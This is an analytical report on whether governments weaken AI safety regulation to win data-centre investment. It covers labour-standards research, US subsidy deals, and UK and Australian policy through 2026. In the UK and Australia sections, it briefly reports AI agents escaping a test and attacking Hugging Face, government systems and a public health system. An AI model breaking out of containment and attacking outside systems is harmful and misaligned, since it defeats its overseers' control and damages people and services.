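A race to the bottom requires both that investors respond to rules and that governments respond to each other, and the first may happen without the second. Researchers have looked for evidence that governments respond to each other mostly in labour standards, where they can compare many countries over many years.

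Davies and Vadlamannati (2013), in *A race to the bottom in labor standards?*, studied 135 countries over 17 years and concluded that when other countries weaken their labour standards, a government tends to weaken its own. Their earlier draft, *A Race to the Bottom in Labour Standards?* (2011), describes the method, applied to 148 developing countries between 1985 and 2002. It measures labour standards with an index of 37 kinds of violation, such as banning strikes or refusing to bargain with a union. They tested whether each country's score followed the average score of all the others, with large economies given more weight.

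If every other country's standards score fell by one point, a country's own score fell by about 0.4. A typical fall elsewhere (one standard deviation) lowered a country's standards by 3.8%. The link was strongest among countries whose standards were already weak.

The link was also clearer for enforcement than for legislation. Governments seemed to keep decent laws but ignore violations. Countries that had ratified two international treaties on union rights had better laws than other countries but worse practice. If AI follows this pattern, counting laws will miss much of the competition. A government could pass a safety law and then give the regulator no staff, or delay the first fines for years.

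The finding is uncertain because standards were falling across most of the sample, and countries may have been reacting to the same events rather than to each other. The usual check is to allow for anything that affected all countries in a given year. When Davies and Vadlamannati did this in the draft, the result reversed, and countries appeared to raise their standards when others lowered theirs. They argue that the check is misleading because a country with strong standards is always compared with an average that leaves out its own high score, which pushes the estimate down. Later researchers share this concern, but without the check, the result depends on a much looser allowance for common trends.

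Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi (2022), in *Has Global Trade Competition Really Led to a Race to the Bottom*, raised a different objection, that countries' standards moving together could mean either that bad practices spread or that good ones do. Davies and Vadlamannati took the general decline as proof that the movement was downward. Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi instead kept only the cases in which the practices of a country's competitors had just got worse, and tested whether the country's own practices then got worse too.

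They also defined competitors more carefully, as countries that export similar goods in large quantities. They found no race to the bottom, with an estimated effect close to zero in both of their datasets, which cover 137 and 144 countries and together span 1985 to 2010. One dataset showed a weak sign of a race when they sorted exports into only ten broad groups, but they distrust that result because such groups count wood exporters and steel exporters as competitors.

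This doesn't quite refute the earlier study, because Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi measured competition to sell exports, while Davies and Vadlamannati were interested in competition for investment. Two countries can compete for the same factory without selling the same goods. Olney (2010) did look at investment and found both parts of a race to the bottom. Foreign investment, especially the types that are easiest to move, rose when a country weakened its employment protection, and countries undercut each other's standards.

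Theory doesn't settle the matter either. Im and McLaren (2021) point out that stronger labour rights may put off a multinational company but also transfer some of its income to local workers. A government with many multinationals therefore has a reason to strengthen those rights as well as a reason to weaken them. Their preliminary data show no strong effect in either direction. The reason to strengthen rules probably applies to some AI rules and not others. A charge on data centres for new power lines takes money from the investor and gives it to residents, which makes it popular. A duty to test for biological weapons doesn't pay residents anything, so a government has less reason to risk losing investment over it.

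Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi's design is the more convincing of the two on labour standards, because it tests whether standards move up or down instead of assuming a direction. The most useful idea for AI may be one that Davies and Vadlamannati mention in passing, that a race to weaken standards can start simply because politicians believe weaker standards attract investment, even if they don't.

### What incentives buy

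Governments compete for investment with money as well as rules, and researchers know more about what governments get for the money. Slattery and Zidar (2020), in *Evaluating State and Local Business Incentives*, examined 543 deals that American states and cities offered to individual companies between 2002 and 2017. These deals differ from tax breaks open to any company that qualifies, such as Virginia's exemption for data centres. The average deal was worth $160 million for about 1,500 promised jobs, but a tenth of the deals cost less than $11,500 per promised job and another tenth cost more than $858,000.

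The researchers found some evidence that the companies brought jobs, but no strong evidence that the deals increased growth in the wider economy. States rarely publish what each company receives, so the data come largely from press releases and news articles, which cover the biggest deals best.

Volkswagen's search for a factory site in the United States shows how states compete for investment. The company began with 400 metropolitan areas, cut the list to 12 and then to two, Chattanooga in Tennessee and Huntsville in Alabama, which are less than two hours' drive apart. Tennessee won in 2008 with a package worth $558 million, in return for 2,000 jobs and almost $1 billion of investment. Alabama had offered at least $386 million.

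Because the losing city is known, Slattery and Zidar could compare it with Chattanooga. Employment in vehicle and other transport manufacturing around Chattanooga rose from about 750 to nearly 3,500, so Volkswagen and its suppliers appear to have delivered what the company promised. State officials had also forecast 14,000 jobs in total once the benefits spread, but Slattery and Zidar could not detect an effect on total employment.

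A subsidy achieves nothing if the company would have come anyway. Economists disagree about how often this happens. Timothy Bartik, whose estimates Slattery and Zidar use, argues that most deals don't change where a company goes, while Slattery's earlier work found that they do influence where the largest projects go. AI data centres are among the largest projects, so Slattery's finding may apply better to them. However, a shortage of electricity can rule out a site whatever the subsidy.

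The most famous pledge that shrank was Foxconn's. In 2017 the Taiwanese company, which assembles iPhones, announced a $10 billion display factory in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, with up to 13,000 jobs, and the state offered about $3 billion in incentives. Foxconn then changed its plans several times, and by the end of 2020 the state's economic development agency counted 579 eligible jobs and about $266 million of investment. In 2021 Foxconn and the state signed a new contract for 1,454 jobs and $672 million of investment, with state tax credits of up to $80 million.

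Wisconsin had tied most of its tax credits to hiring and investment, so it paid nothing when Foxconn missed its early targets. Those conditions worked, but local governments had already spent heavily on land, roads and water pipes. The law that approved the package also exempted the project from some state wetland permits and from a state environmental impact statement, regardless of how many people Foxconn hired.

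If a project delivers only a tenth of the promised jobs, a state can pay a tenth of the subsidy, but it can't easily reintroduce a matching share of a safety bill it dropped. A government that makes concessions on safety in return for a pledge therefore takes on more of the risk that the project shrinks than one that offers tax credits.

(Part of the Foxconn site did eventually find a use. Microsoft bought land there and began building data centres.)

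### Why politicians offer them anyway

If incentives so often cost more than they bring in, politicians must get something else from them. In *Pass the Bucks* (2014), Jensen, Malesky and colleagues tested whether incentives win them votes. In a 2009 survey, they asked 1,974 Americans to imagine that their state had competed for a factory with 1,000 jobs. Respondents read either that the state had won or that it had lost, and that its tax break was bigger than, the same as or smaller than its rivals' offers. They then said whether this would change their vote for the governor.

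Winning the factory helped the governor most, but a generous offer helped more when the state lost than when it won. Governors who outbid their rivals and still lost gained about 5% among all voters and nearly 11% among independents. When the state won, the size of the offer made almost no difference in a simple comparison. Incentives seem to help politicians mainly by protecting them if the state loses, because the offer shows that the governor tried.

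The survey is limited because its question was hypothetical and respondents learned how many jobs were at stake but not what the tax break would cost them. But Jud, a political scientist at Emory University, later found in another American survey experiment that politicians can lose support if they subsidise a foreign project that voters don't expect to improve life in their community. That could easily apply to a data centre, which employs few people once it is running and may compete with residents for power.

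Real decisions also provide some evidence. According to Washington Monthly's *How Cities Compete for Business* (2013), Jensen, Malesky and Matthew Walsh found that cities run by elected mayors offer incentives differently from those run by appointed managers. The researchers take this as a sign that voter pressure, rather than bad economic advice, is behind the wasteful deals.

Claiming credit works only if voters can see the favour. Politicians can announce a tax break with a figure and a ceremony, but they don't publicise a bill they have shelved, so the wish to claim credit explains subsidies better than it explains a quiet retreat on safety. It does fit a minister who promises investors light regulation in front of a new data centre, because the promise shows voters that the government is trying to attract investment.

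### How to detect regulatory chill

Regulatory chill, in which a government is frightened out of adopting a rule, is hard to study because the result looks the same as if the government had never wanted the rule. The legal scholars Daniel Esty and Damien Geradin argued in 1998 that nobody could prove regulatory chill, because it would mean hearing "the bell that does not ring".

Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi tested indirectly whether fear of competitors holds governments back from raising labour standards. They assumed that unions always press for better standards. If fear of competitors does hold governments back, they should give way to unions more readily once their competitors have raised their own standards. The study found no such pattern in labour rights.

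The same test could one day work for AI, but too few governments have passed binding safety rules to run it now. The results would also be hard to interpret, because a country that legislates soon after its neighbour may no longer fear being undercut, or may just be copying a good law. For now, the evidence has to come from individual cases.

Timing is the first thing to check, but it is useful only if the government had shown some intention to regulate. An election promise, a consultation or a draft bill makes a later retreat visible. Even then, governments delay bills for many ordinary reasons, such as a crowded parliamentary calendar. The evidence is stronger if one clause disappears soon after a company objected to it while the rest of the bill goes ahead.

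The date a company announces an investment can mislead researchers about whether the investment influenced regulation. Volkswagen compared hundreds of places and asked a dozen for proposals before it announced anything, and ministers would have known of its interest long before the public did. If a government drops a bill in March and a company announces a data centre in June, dropping the bill may still have been part of the deal. Researchers need the date of the first serious talks, which is usually much harder to find.

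Internal documents can show that officials feared losing an investment. Minutes of meetings, advice to ministers and emails sometimes come out through freedom-of-information requests, parliamentary inquiries or court cases. The best evidence would be a note, written before the decision, in which an official warns that a particular duty would put a particular project at risk. It would show that the fear existed, though the minister might have dropped the duty for another reason. A lack of such notes is weaker evidence that there was no fear, because governments often withhold commercial information. And if Lindblom was right that officials defer to business without being asked, nobody would have needed to write the warning down.

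Jensen and Malesky's experiment suggests some caution about taking ministers at their word when they say they gave way to attract investment. Voters reward politicians for courting investors, so a minister who says "we did this for investment" may be boasting. The real reason might be one that sounds worse, such as pressure from a foreign government. The statement is stronger evidence if the minister made it in private, or had argued for the rule until the investor appeared.

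None of these shows what the government would have done without the pledge. To estimate that, researchers need to compare it with a similar government that received no pledge. Suppose two countries promise the same testing law, and only one receives a pledge for a large data centre. If both shelve the law within a few months, the cause is more likely something they share, such as a change of mind among experts. If only the country with the pledge shelves it, the pledge may be the cause, although the company may have chosen that country because it expected the law to fail.

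Chattanooga and Huntsville make a close comparison because they are similar places that were on the same company's shortlist. This kind of comparison is less reliable for studying regulation, because the runner-up was also bidding for the project and may have weakened its own rules in the hope of winning. If it did, the comparison would make the pledge look harmless even though the competition for it had affected both places. A country that was never in the running avoids this problem, but it is a poorer match because of whatever led the company to ignore it, such as expensive power or a small market.

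## The United Kingdom: a promised AI bill, American investment and access to models

The British government promised a binding safety rule before most of the large American investment pledges arrived, so its retreat from that promise is easier to date than most such retreats. The people who described the retreat gave more than one reason for it.

### A promise and a delay

Labour's manifesto for the July 2024 election promised binding regulation of the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models. In the King's Speech later that month, which set out its plans for legislation, the new government said only that it would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation", and its list of bills did not include one on AI. In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said that a law would follow in 2025 and would turn the developers' voluntary testing agreements into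 legal duties.

Those agreements let a government body, now called the AI Security Institute (AISI), examine new models, sometimes before release. The planned bill was short and, according to a Guardian report of February 2025, would have required companies to hand over their large models to the institute for testing.

In the same report, three anonymous Labour sources said that the bill, which ministers had meant to publish before Christmas, would not reach Parliament before the summer. One said that a version had existed for months but that Donald Trump's election had put it in doubt, and that ministers did not want to make Britain less attractive to AI companies. Another said there were still no hard proposals. In public, the government said it remained committed to legislating.

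There is good evidence of the delay, since the bill never appeared, but the evidence for the motive is weaker because it comes from unnamed people describing what ministers were thinking. Fear of losing investment and a wish to stay close to Washington are also hard to separate, since a British testing law would have applied mainly to American companies. Some public evidence for the second motive came that same month, when Britain joined the United States in declining to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit.

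The delay then grew longer because ministers were fighting the House of Lords over whether developers could train models on creative work without permission. By June 2025 the Guardian was reporting that ministers wanted a broader bill covering copyright as well as safety, which would take at least another year.

Some investment pledges did come before the reported delay. In January 2025 the government published a plan for AI growth alongside £14 billion of pledges from three companies, mostly for data centres. Ministers considering the safety bill that winter would have known about these pledges. But the duty in the bill applied to models regardless of where companies built their data centres, so dropping the duty to protect the investment made sense only if ministers expected companies to retaliate or had misjudged their own bargaining position.

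### The £31 billion

The largest pledges came in September 2025, when President Trump made a state visit and the two governments signed the Tech Prosperity Deal. American companies announced about £31 billion of investment alongside it.

| Company | Pledge | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | £22 billion | Data centres and the running of its British business, 2025 to 2028 |
| Google | £5 billion | A data centre near London, research and engineering, over two years |
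| CoreWeave | £1.5 billion | AI data centres in Scotland |
| Salesforce | £1.4 billion | Expansion of its British business |
| AI Pathfinder | £1 billion | Computing capacity |
| BlackRock | £500 million | Data centres |
| Scale AI | £39 million | Expansion of its British office |

Microsoft accounted for about 70% of the total. Roughly half of its share was for running its British operations, and it would presumably have paid for much of that anyway. The companies did not owe any of this money to the British government.

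The deal was a memorandum of understanding between the two governments on AI, nuclear energy and quantum computing. The companies were not parties to it. On AI, the governments said they would work together on research, encourage "pro-innovation" policy and continue the cooperation between AISI and its American counterpart. The memorandum created no legal obligations, so neither government had to change its laws. It would take effect only alongside progress on a wider trade agreement from May 2025.

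These pledges came about seven months after the Guardian reported the delay, so they cannot have caused it. Ministers may have delayed the bill in the hope of attracting such pledges, and the January announcements had given them grounds for that hope. The pledges may also have made the bill harder to revive, because a government that had just celebrated £31 billion from American technology companies would have been reluctant to introduce a law that some of those companies disliked.

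In December 2025 the United States paused the deal. According to press reports, American officials were frustrated by slow progress on the trade agreement. They objected to Britain's food standards, its online safety rules and its digital services tax, a 2% levy on the British revenue of large search engines, social media services and online marketplaces. The complaints did not include AI safety testing, and Britain had no AI bill at the time.

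The pause suspended cooperation between the governments but not the companies' projects. It still showed British ministers that Washington was willing to use technology cooperation to put pressure on Britain over domestic rules that had little to do with AI. A minister considering a testing law in 2026 had to allow for similar pressure, even if no company had objected to the law.

### Why OpenAI paused Stargate UK

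OpenAI's contribution to the September announcements was Stargate UK, a project with Nvidia and the British data centre company Nscale. OpenAI said it would explore taking up to 8,000 of Nvidia's AI chips in early 2026, and perhaps 31,000 later. Nscale would supply the computing, with OpenAI as its customer. This was a very weak investment pledge, because OpenAI promised only to explore becoming a customer.

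In April 2026 OpenAI paused the project. It said it would go ahead when conditions such as regulation and energy costs allowed long-term investment, but set no date.

The complaint about energy is understandable, since British businesses pay some of the highest electricity prices in the developed world. OpenAI did not specify what it meant by regulation, but reports suggested it meant copyright. In December 2024 ministers had proposed letting developers train AI models on published work unless its owner objected. By March 2026, after a long campaign by musicians, writers and film-makers, ministers no longer favoured this.

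Safety testing is an unlikely explanation, because Britain had no law requiring it and the bill that would have introduced one had been on hold for more than a year. OpenAI was already cooperating with AISI, and its memorandum with the British government was voluntary.

Copyright explains the pause better than safety does, but not completely. English law restricts copying for training only when the copying takes place in Britain. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) recounts how this affected the photo agency Getty Images when it sued the developer Stability AI. By the time of the trial, Getty accepted that there was no evidence that training had taken place in Britain and dropped that part of its claim. Copyright is therefore a good reason to avoid training a model in Britain. Stargate UK, however, was mainly meant to run OpenAI's finished models for British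 customers who wanted their data to stay in the country. Expensive electricity would harm that business directly, but a ban on unlicensed training would not. OpenAI may have mentioned regulation partly because the pause gave it a chance to press for a change it already wanted.

Whatever the mix of reasons, OpenAI paused the project while the UK had no binding rules for frontier models. If ministers shelved the safety bill to secure projects like this one, the concession did not prevent the pause.

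The project was also small compared with the government's other plans. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, told MPs in July 2026 that he had negotiated for 100,000 AI chips to be installed in Britain, the largest such deployment in Europe. He also said the AI Growth Zones had drawn more than £28 billion of private investment with almost no public money. His evidence is in the Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026).

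Narayan told the same MPs that chips make up 70% to 75% of a data centre's value. The companies that make them are mostly abroad, which is a good reason to discount the £28 billion. If those shares apply, only £7 billion to £8.4 billion of it would go on everything else, including construction, cooling and power equipment. The committee's chair, the Labour MP Liam Byrne, also raised a complaint from the peer Beeban Kidron and others that the zones gave American companies cut-price electricity. Narayan defended the zones as the foundation of Britain's technological independence, because British AI companies also need computing power at home.

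### Pressure to legislate returns

In July 2026 OpenAI agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. There were then reports of agents attacking government systems in Australia, the United States and Canada. Andy Burnham, who became prime minister that summer, inherited the question of whether voluntary testing was still enough.

Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, put that question to Narayan on 4 September. In her letter, the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she also objected that Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, had taken a global lobbying role at Anthropic while remaining chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds research, much of it on AI. She called this a clear conflict of interest. Clifford's appointment shows how close the government and the developers had become,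 but not that Anthropic used the connection to oppose a safety law.

More than 70 MPs and peers then asked Burnham to support Labour MP Alex Sobel's proposed ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The government answered that a ban was not the right approach, Stan (2026) reported in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*. A week later, Narayan (2026) assured Byrne in a letter that he was "keeping the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

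Soon afterwards, at the Labour conference, Narayan sounded less open to legislation. He said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He claimed that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, because it lacked the energy and data centres to build it and because copyright law made it illegal to develop a large language model there. John Buyers, a lawyer at CMS quoted by Breese, replied that Narayan was overstating the law. Copyright owners might sue a developer that trains on unlicensed work, but the training is unlikely to be a crime, and training on licensed material is lawful.

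Even if Narayan had been right about copyright, his argument would not have answered the case for a testing law. The models that worried MPs were built abroad and used in Britain, so a rule that stops people from building such models in Britain would not affect them. His other point was the shortage of data centres, which his own department was working to end.

### New powers over models, new conditions for data centres

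On 12 October, Narayan (2026) told Parliament in *Artificial Intelligence Policy* that Britain could not rely solely on developers to assess the risks of their own products. He announced a specialist team to respond to major incidents involving AI agents, and said the government would consider using the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, already before Parliament, to protect essential services.

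A week later the government proposed a new clause for that bill. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the clause is meant to find out how AI-related security incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. The details were to be set in secondary legislation after consultation with industry.

In a critical commentary, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) argued that the clause could reach further than its purpose suggests. If an energy company runs part of its network with an American AI model, for example, the developer could count as a critical supplier to an essential service, wherever it is based. Ministers could then inspect the developer, test its systems, require it to run its own tests and impose sanctions if it refused. Smith objected that the government had introduced such broad powers at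 a late stage, when Parliament would probably have only one day to examine them.

This differs from the law Labour promised in 2024. Its coverage depends on who uses a model, so it could miss a dangerous one that no essential service relied on. It also lets ministers demand tests rather than placing a standing duty on every frontier developer. But it is a market-access rule, and the government would have had no reason to propose one if it believed it could not regulate foreign developers.

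On 28 October the government also set five tests for data centres in HM Treasury's *The Data Centre Covenant* (2026). All data centres are encouraged to meet them, and "strategic" ones must do so to qualify for extra government help. Operators have to pay the energy costs they create and make credible commitments for the grid capacity they request. They must agree a plan with local people for investment in the area, such as in parks or transport, and report their energy and water use every year. New buildings should use at most 30% more electricity than their computing equipment needs. Operators should also create lasting jobs, pay for apprenticeships and favour British suppliers.

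These four tests, on bills, communities, the environment and jobs, do not require anyone to check what the models running in the buildings can do. If such a requirement belongs under any of the tests, it is the fifth, "Strengthen Britain's security".

The Covenant is a clear case of conditionality, and the government introduced it six months after OpenAI had cited energy costs and regulation as reasons to pause. A government that feared relocation would be expected to do the reverse, since developers can escape the Covenant, unlike a testing duty on products, by building abroad. One explanation is that the Covenant comes with help that some developers will want enough to accept the conditions. Another is that voters can see its benefits, such as lower bills or a new park.

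Nvidia offered a different kind of contribution that autumn, $250 million worth of computing for AI safety research. The offer could be valuable because studying frontier models takes large amounts of computing. It also rewards a government's interest in safety, which the usual account of companies bargaining for weak rules leaves out. But it imposes no duty on any developer, and research that depends on a company's gift is easier to interrupt than government-funded research.

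### The committee's case for a law

Byrne's committee, by then renamed the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, published its own proposals on 18 November. *Guardrails for growth* (2026, HC 689) argues that Britain needs legislation for frontier AI. Seven of the committee's 11 members are MPs from the governing Labour Party.

The report sets out ten gaps in British protection. Three concern testing. AISI has no legal right to examine a model, no independent party has to verify a developer's safety claims, and developers don't have to produce evidence of safety before release. Two more are covered by safety rules in other countries: developers don't have to report incidents, and the government has no power to restrict or halt a model.

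Another gap is that nobody has defined which harms and levels of risk are acceptable, so a regulator could demand tests but would have no agreed way to decide whether a model had failed.

Most discussion of safety rules leaves out two of the gaps. The committee wants controls on how developers train, contain and use models internally before selling them. It also wants stronger safeguards for irreversible releases. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone can copy them and the developer cannot recall them. The last two gaps are weak liability for harm and poor protection for whistleblowers.

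The committee does not think one law could close all of these gaps. It suggests combining five approaches: targeted rules for known risks, a general duty on developers to prevent harm, digital rights for the public, criminal penalties for misuse and an international convention.

The committee argues that a safety law could help the economy, whereas ministers had reportedly feared it would drive away investment. It reasons that people won't use AI they don't trust, that recent incidents have damaged trust, and that most of the economic benefit comes from using AI. It cites estimates from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, that AI could raise British labour productivity growth by 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year. The committee puts this at up to £38 billion of extra output annually, which matches the top of the range. The bottom would be about £12 billion.

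These figures compare an economy that adopts AI with one that doesn't, so they measure the benefit of adoption rather than what a safety law would add. The law would help growth only if it made people trust AI more and so use it more. That is plausible for hospitals and banks, which are cautious buyers, but an office worker who already uses a chatbot every day probably wouldn't use it more because of a new law. Still, if most of the benefit comes from using AI, a government would be wrong to judge a rule only by its effect on data centre construction, which is the smaller part of the economy that the rule affects.

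The main obstacle is that American and Chinese companies develop most of the leading models. The committee describes these companies as outside Britain's jurisdiction.

### Reynolds's argument about access

Burnham seemed to move towards the committee's position on 30 November. AISI had just written to him that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them, though it was highly uncertain about this. He told MPs that the national cyber agency had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. He then set out four principles, which *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) transcribes. He said that people must stay in control of AI, developers must be open about risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts must be able to check developers' work, and AI should serve good ends. He intended these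 principles to start an international conversation, which he would lead when Britain took over the presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027.

Six days later the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, ruled out a national law. He said it was "not as easy" as passing a law and watching the risks disappear (Corbett, 2026, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*). His main reason, he told the BBC, was that Britain would be worse protected if it took a legal step and "as a result of that, lost access to the frontier models". He also said that independent testing before release should not become a legal duty, and that no country could bring in such a law alone.

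Officials also feared that a new regulator could lead to AISI losing its early access to American models, according to the Guardian, as cited in *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'* (Constantin, 2026). Byrne replied that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

Reynolds described a possible loss but did not say that any company had threatened one. He also did not distinguish between several things that Britain could lose. Businesses and the public could be unable to buy a model, or could get it months late. AISI could lose the chance to test models before release. British security teams could lose early use of models that are good at finding software weaknesses, which would leave them defending hospitals and banks with older tools than the attackers had.

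A complete withdrawal from sale is the least likely of these. HM Treasury calls Britain the world's third largest AI market, after the United States and China, so a developer that left would give up a lot of revenue and leave its British customers to any competitor that stayed. The duty would probably cost little for companies that already let AISI test their models, unless the tests held up a release for months or the regulator demanded expensive changes. A company might still leave, or threaten to leave, to discourage larger countries from copying the law.

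A delay costs the company much less. A developer that released a model in Britain six weeks after the United States would lose six weeks of British sales. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the European Union, compared with the United States. She blames regulation. But Britain had no frontier AI law, so its 7% must have other causes, such as privacy rules or a company's own priorities. The EU, which has such a law, had a rate only four percentage points higher, and its other digital laws could explain some of that difference. This suggests that a British testing law would cause some delay, but not that it would end the country's access to new models.

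AISI's early access is the easiest thing for a company to withdraw. A developer that stopped sharing unreleased models would lose some useful testing and the government's goodwill, but no sales. The officials' fear is therefore reasonable. It also supports the committee's proposal, because a company that can end access whenever it dislikes a government decision has leverage over every such decision. A legal right to test models before they go on sale would remove much of that leverage, provided the government was willing to enforce it by keeping untested models off the market.

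Burnham's account makes a hostile reaction from the developers look less likely. He told MPs that he had spoken to leading laboratories, including Anthropic, and that some people in the industry thought intervention was needed. They may have meant an international agreement, which would bind their competitors too. A company can want that and still oppose a British law that applies only to sales in Britain. Even so, ministers had evidence that some developers would accept rules in principle.

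Byrne's reply works well for models that companies sell as a service, because the developer deals with British customers and a regulator can fine or bar it. It works badly for open-weight models, which people can download from abroad without buying anything. It also does not directly cover models that a company uses only internally. Parliament could make the company disclose its internal safeguards as a condition of selling in Britain, but could not easily verify the disclosures.

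### Who controls access

The reason ministers gave for holding back had changed by December 2026. In early 2025 the anonymous sources cited Washington and Britain's attractiveness to AI companies, but Reynolds cited access to models. Losing access would be worse than losing a pledge, because British companies and public services already use the models, whereas a pledged data centre doesn't exist yet. The ministers' motives may not have changed, though. A minister worried about losing both cyber defences and a data centre would probably mention the cyber defences, because they sound like the better reason.

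Investment also still mattered. The Covenant sets a target of 6 gigawatts of AI data centre capacity by 2030, partly to secure "access to AI models locally". The government therefore counts access to models among the benefits of investment.

The connection between the two is weaker than the Covenant implies. An American company that runs its model in a data centre in Britain still controls the model and can stop offering it. The data centre does protect against a worldwide shortage of computing power. It also gives the government something to bargain with, since the owner would not want its expensive chips to stand idle.

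Chips that British companies and public bodies can use themselves are a better alternative, because Britain could then run open-weight models if a developer withdrew its own. The strategy Narayan described to MPs in July would move Britain towards this by securing enough chips now, buying them from more suppliers, and eventually designing some in Britain. However, the strongest open-weight models increasingly come from China, and Byrne's committee is worried about how hard they are to control.

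The American government may control access more than any company does. Byrne said at the July hearing that the United States had delayed Britain's access to particular advanced models in recent weeks, and Narayan did not dispute it. Britain had no frontier AI law at the time, so staying unregulated had not guaranteed access, just as it had not kept Stargate UK going. If Washington can withhold models for its own reasons, a British testing law is only one of many things that might provoke it to do so, along with the digital services tax and food standards. Switching to another American developer would not help then, because Washington could restrict them all at once.

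This helps explain Burnham's preference for an international agreement. If countries shared a rule, no single one could be punished for having it. But an agreement would need the consent of the United States and probably China, and the committee does not want to wait for them. It called for evidence on a convention to coincide with Britain's G20 presidency, and recommended domestic laws in the meantime. Australia, where an agent had attacked a public health system, announced its own binding rules.

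## Australia: mandatory guardrails shelved, then binding rules announced after a security breach

The Australian government shelved one set of binding AI rules in 2025 and announced another in November 2026. Anthony Albanese's Labor Party was in power throughout, so a change of government can't explain the reversal. For most of that time, OpenAI and a partner of Anthropic were planning very large data centres in Australia.

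### Why the government shelved the guardrails

In September 2024 Ed Husic, then the industry minister, proposed ten mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings. Companies would have had to test their systems, keep records and make sure that a person could step in. The proposal also covered advanced general-purpose models, so it would have applied to frontier developers. Husic made the proposal in a consultation paper rather than a bill, and he lost his post after the May 2025 election.

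That August the Productivity Commission, which advises the government on economic policy, recommended pausing the guardrails until officials had worked out where existing law fell short. It projected that AI could add A$116 billion to the economy. Alex Antic, an AI specialist at UNSW Canberra, called the projections speculative in *Making AI safe, responsible and productive for Australia* (The Policymaker, 2025). He argued that officials should use a study of the gaps to improve the guardrails rather than postpone them. Lawmakers had written consumer law and medical device rules without considering AI that deceives people or makes its own plans, and he doubted that minor amendments would be enough.

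The government sided with the Commission. Its National AI Plan of December 2025 left out the guardrails and relied on existing law, with a new AI Safety Institute to evaluate models.

Attracting data centres was one of the plan's aims, as New Kerala reported. Ministers had also listed attracting investment first among AI's opportunities when they announced the institute a month earlier, in the Australian Government's *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute*. But the government defended the lack of new safety rules by pointing to existing law. The plan's safety chapter, *Keep Australians safe*, cites a Treasury review which found that Australians have the same strong consumer protections for AI products as for other goods. The government's 2026 reply to a Senate inquiry, *Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence AI Government response*, again called existing law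 "robust" and the foundation for dealing with AI risks.

Ministers may also have had reasons they didn't write down. *We are walking and chewing gum at the same time* (Middleton, 2026) reports that some people inside Labor wanted to minimise regulation and attract frontier companies with legal exemptions. Others were much more wary of AI.

Two good alternative explanations for dropping the guardrails are the change of minister and the government's growing enthusiasm for AI. Middleton recounts how the government first tried to stop public servants from using personal AI accounts at work, but found it couldn't enforce the ban. By August 2026 every department had a chief AI officer and staff whose job was to promote the technology. This change in attitude might have led the government to drop the guardrails even without the offer of a data centre.

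The dates leave it unclear whether investment pledges influenced the retreat. The Commission gave its advice four months before OpenAI announced its Sydney project, which suggests the project didn't start the retreat. But OpenAI announced the project in the same month the plan came out, and the companies had presumably been talking to officials for some time.

### Two very large projects without approval

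OpenAI is working with the Australian data centre company NextDC on a planned 612-megawatt site in Sydney. Anthropic has a local partner for a 2.16-gigawatt data centre in Queensland, about three and a half times as large. Economists expect the country's data centre build-out to be worth A$150 billion by 2030.

In late September 2026, neither project had the approvals it needed, according to The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health* (2026). New South Wales had not approved the Sydney site, and its officials were still waiting for planning documents. The Queensland project still needed approval from the state government and the Foreign Investment Review Board, the federal body that screens foreign investment.

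A government has a good deal of power over a project it hasn't approved. It can refuse the project or attach conditions without breaking a promise or paying compensation. It can also delay its decision, which hurts a developer that needs computing power soon. After approval, any new condition looks like a change to the deal, and other investors will notice.

Albanese made this argument himself in a July 2026 speech, *AI in Australia's interests* (Albanese, 2026). He said AI companies need Australian land and energy, so Australia can set the terms, but only if it acts early: "We cannot revisit this issue after companies have built whatever they want".

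This is close to the opposite of the obsolescing bargain, in which the host government gains power once the investor has built. Both can be true because they apply to different kinds of rules. A government can raise a tax on a finished building, but it can't easily move the building away from a housing site or redesign its power supply, so it has to set rules about location and energy before construction.

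Albanese listed Australia's attractions as space, sunlight, skilled graduates, a reliable legal system and stable democracy. Other countries have some of these too, so Australia's power to refuse gives it less leverage.

Several governments also control the permits. New South Wales decides on the Sydney site, while the federal government would write any national AI law. Middleton describes the states as jostling for investment, so one might approve a project on easy terms to keep it from a neighbour. Albanese warned against approaching the world as "a disparate collection of states and councils", and asked the state leaders to agree to a single national framework. That would stop the Australian states from undercutting each other, but Malaysia or Texas could still undercut Australia.

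### The July 2026 standards

In March 2026 the government published expectations for large data centres. In July Albanese announced that he would make these expectations compulsory as part of new Australian Standards for AI. He planned to bring the legislation to Parliament in early 2027.

The operators of large new data centres would have to:

- underwrite new power supply and pay their full share of the cost of connecting to the grid;
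- put at least as much energy into the grid as they take out;
- reduce their power use when the grid is under strain;
- use as little water as possible and pay for any extra water infrastructure they need.

The energy duty is substantial. A 612-megawatt data centre running at full power all year would use about 5.4 terawatt-hours of electricity. Solar farms average perhaps a quarter of their maximum output, so an operator would need about 2,400 megawatts of panels to generate that much, plus batteries or another source for the night.

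In return, the Australian Government's *AI in Australia's interests*, the press release issued with the speech, promised developers faster approvals and a simpler way to prove compliance. *Australia to develop world-first framework for AI investment*, from Austrade, the government agency that promotes foreign investment, promised investors the same. This trade is sensible for both sides if approvals do get faster.

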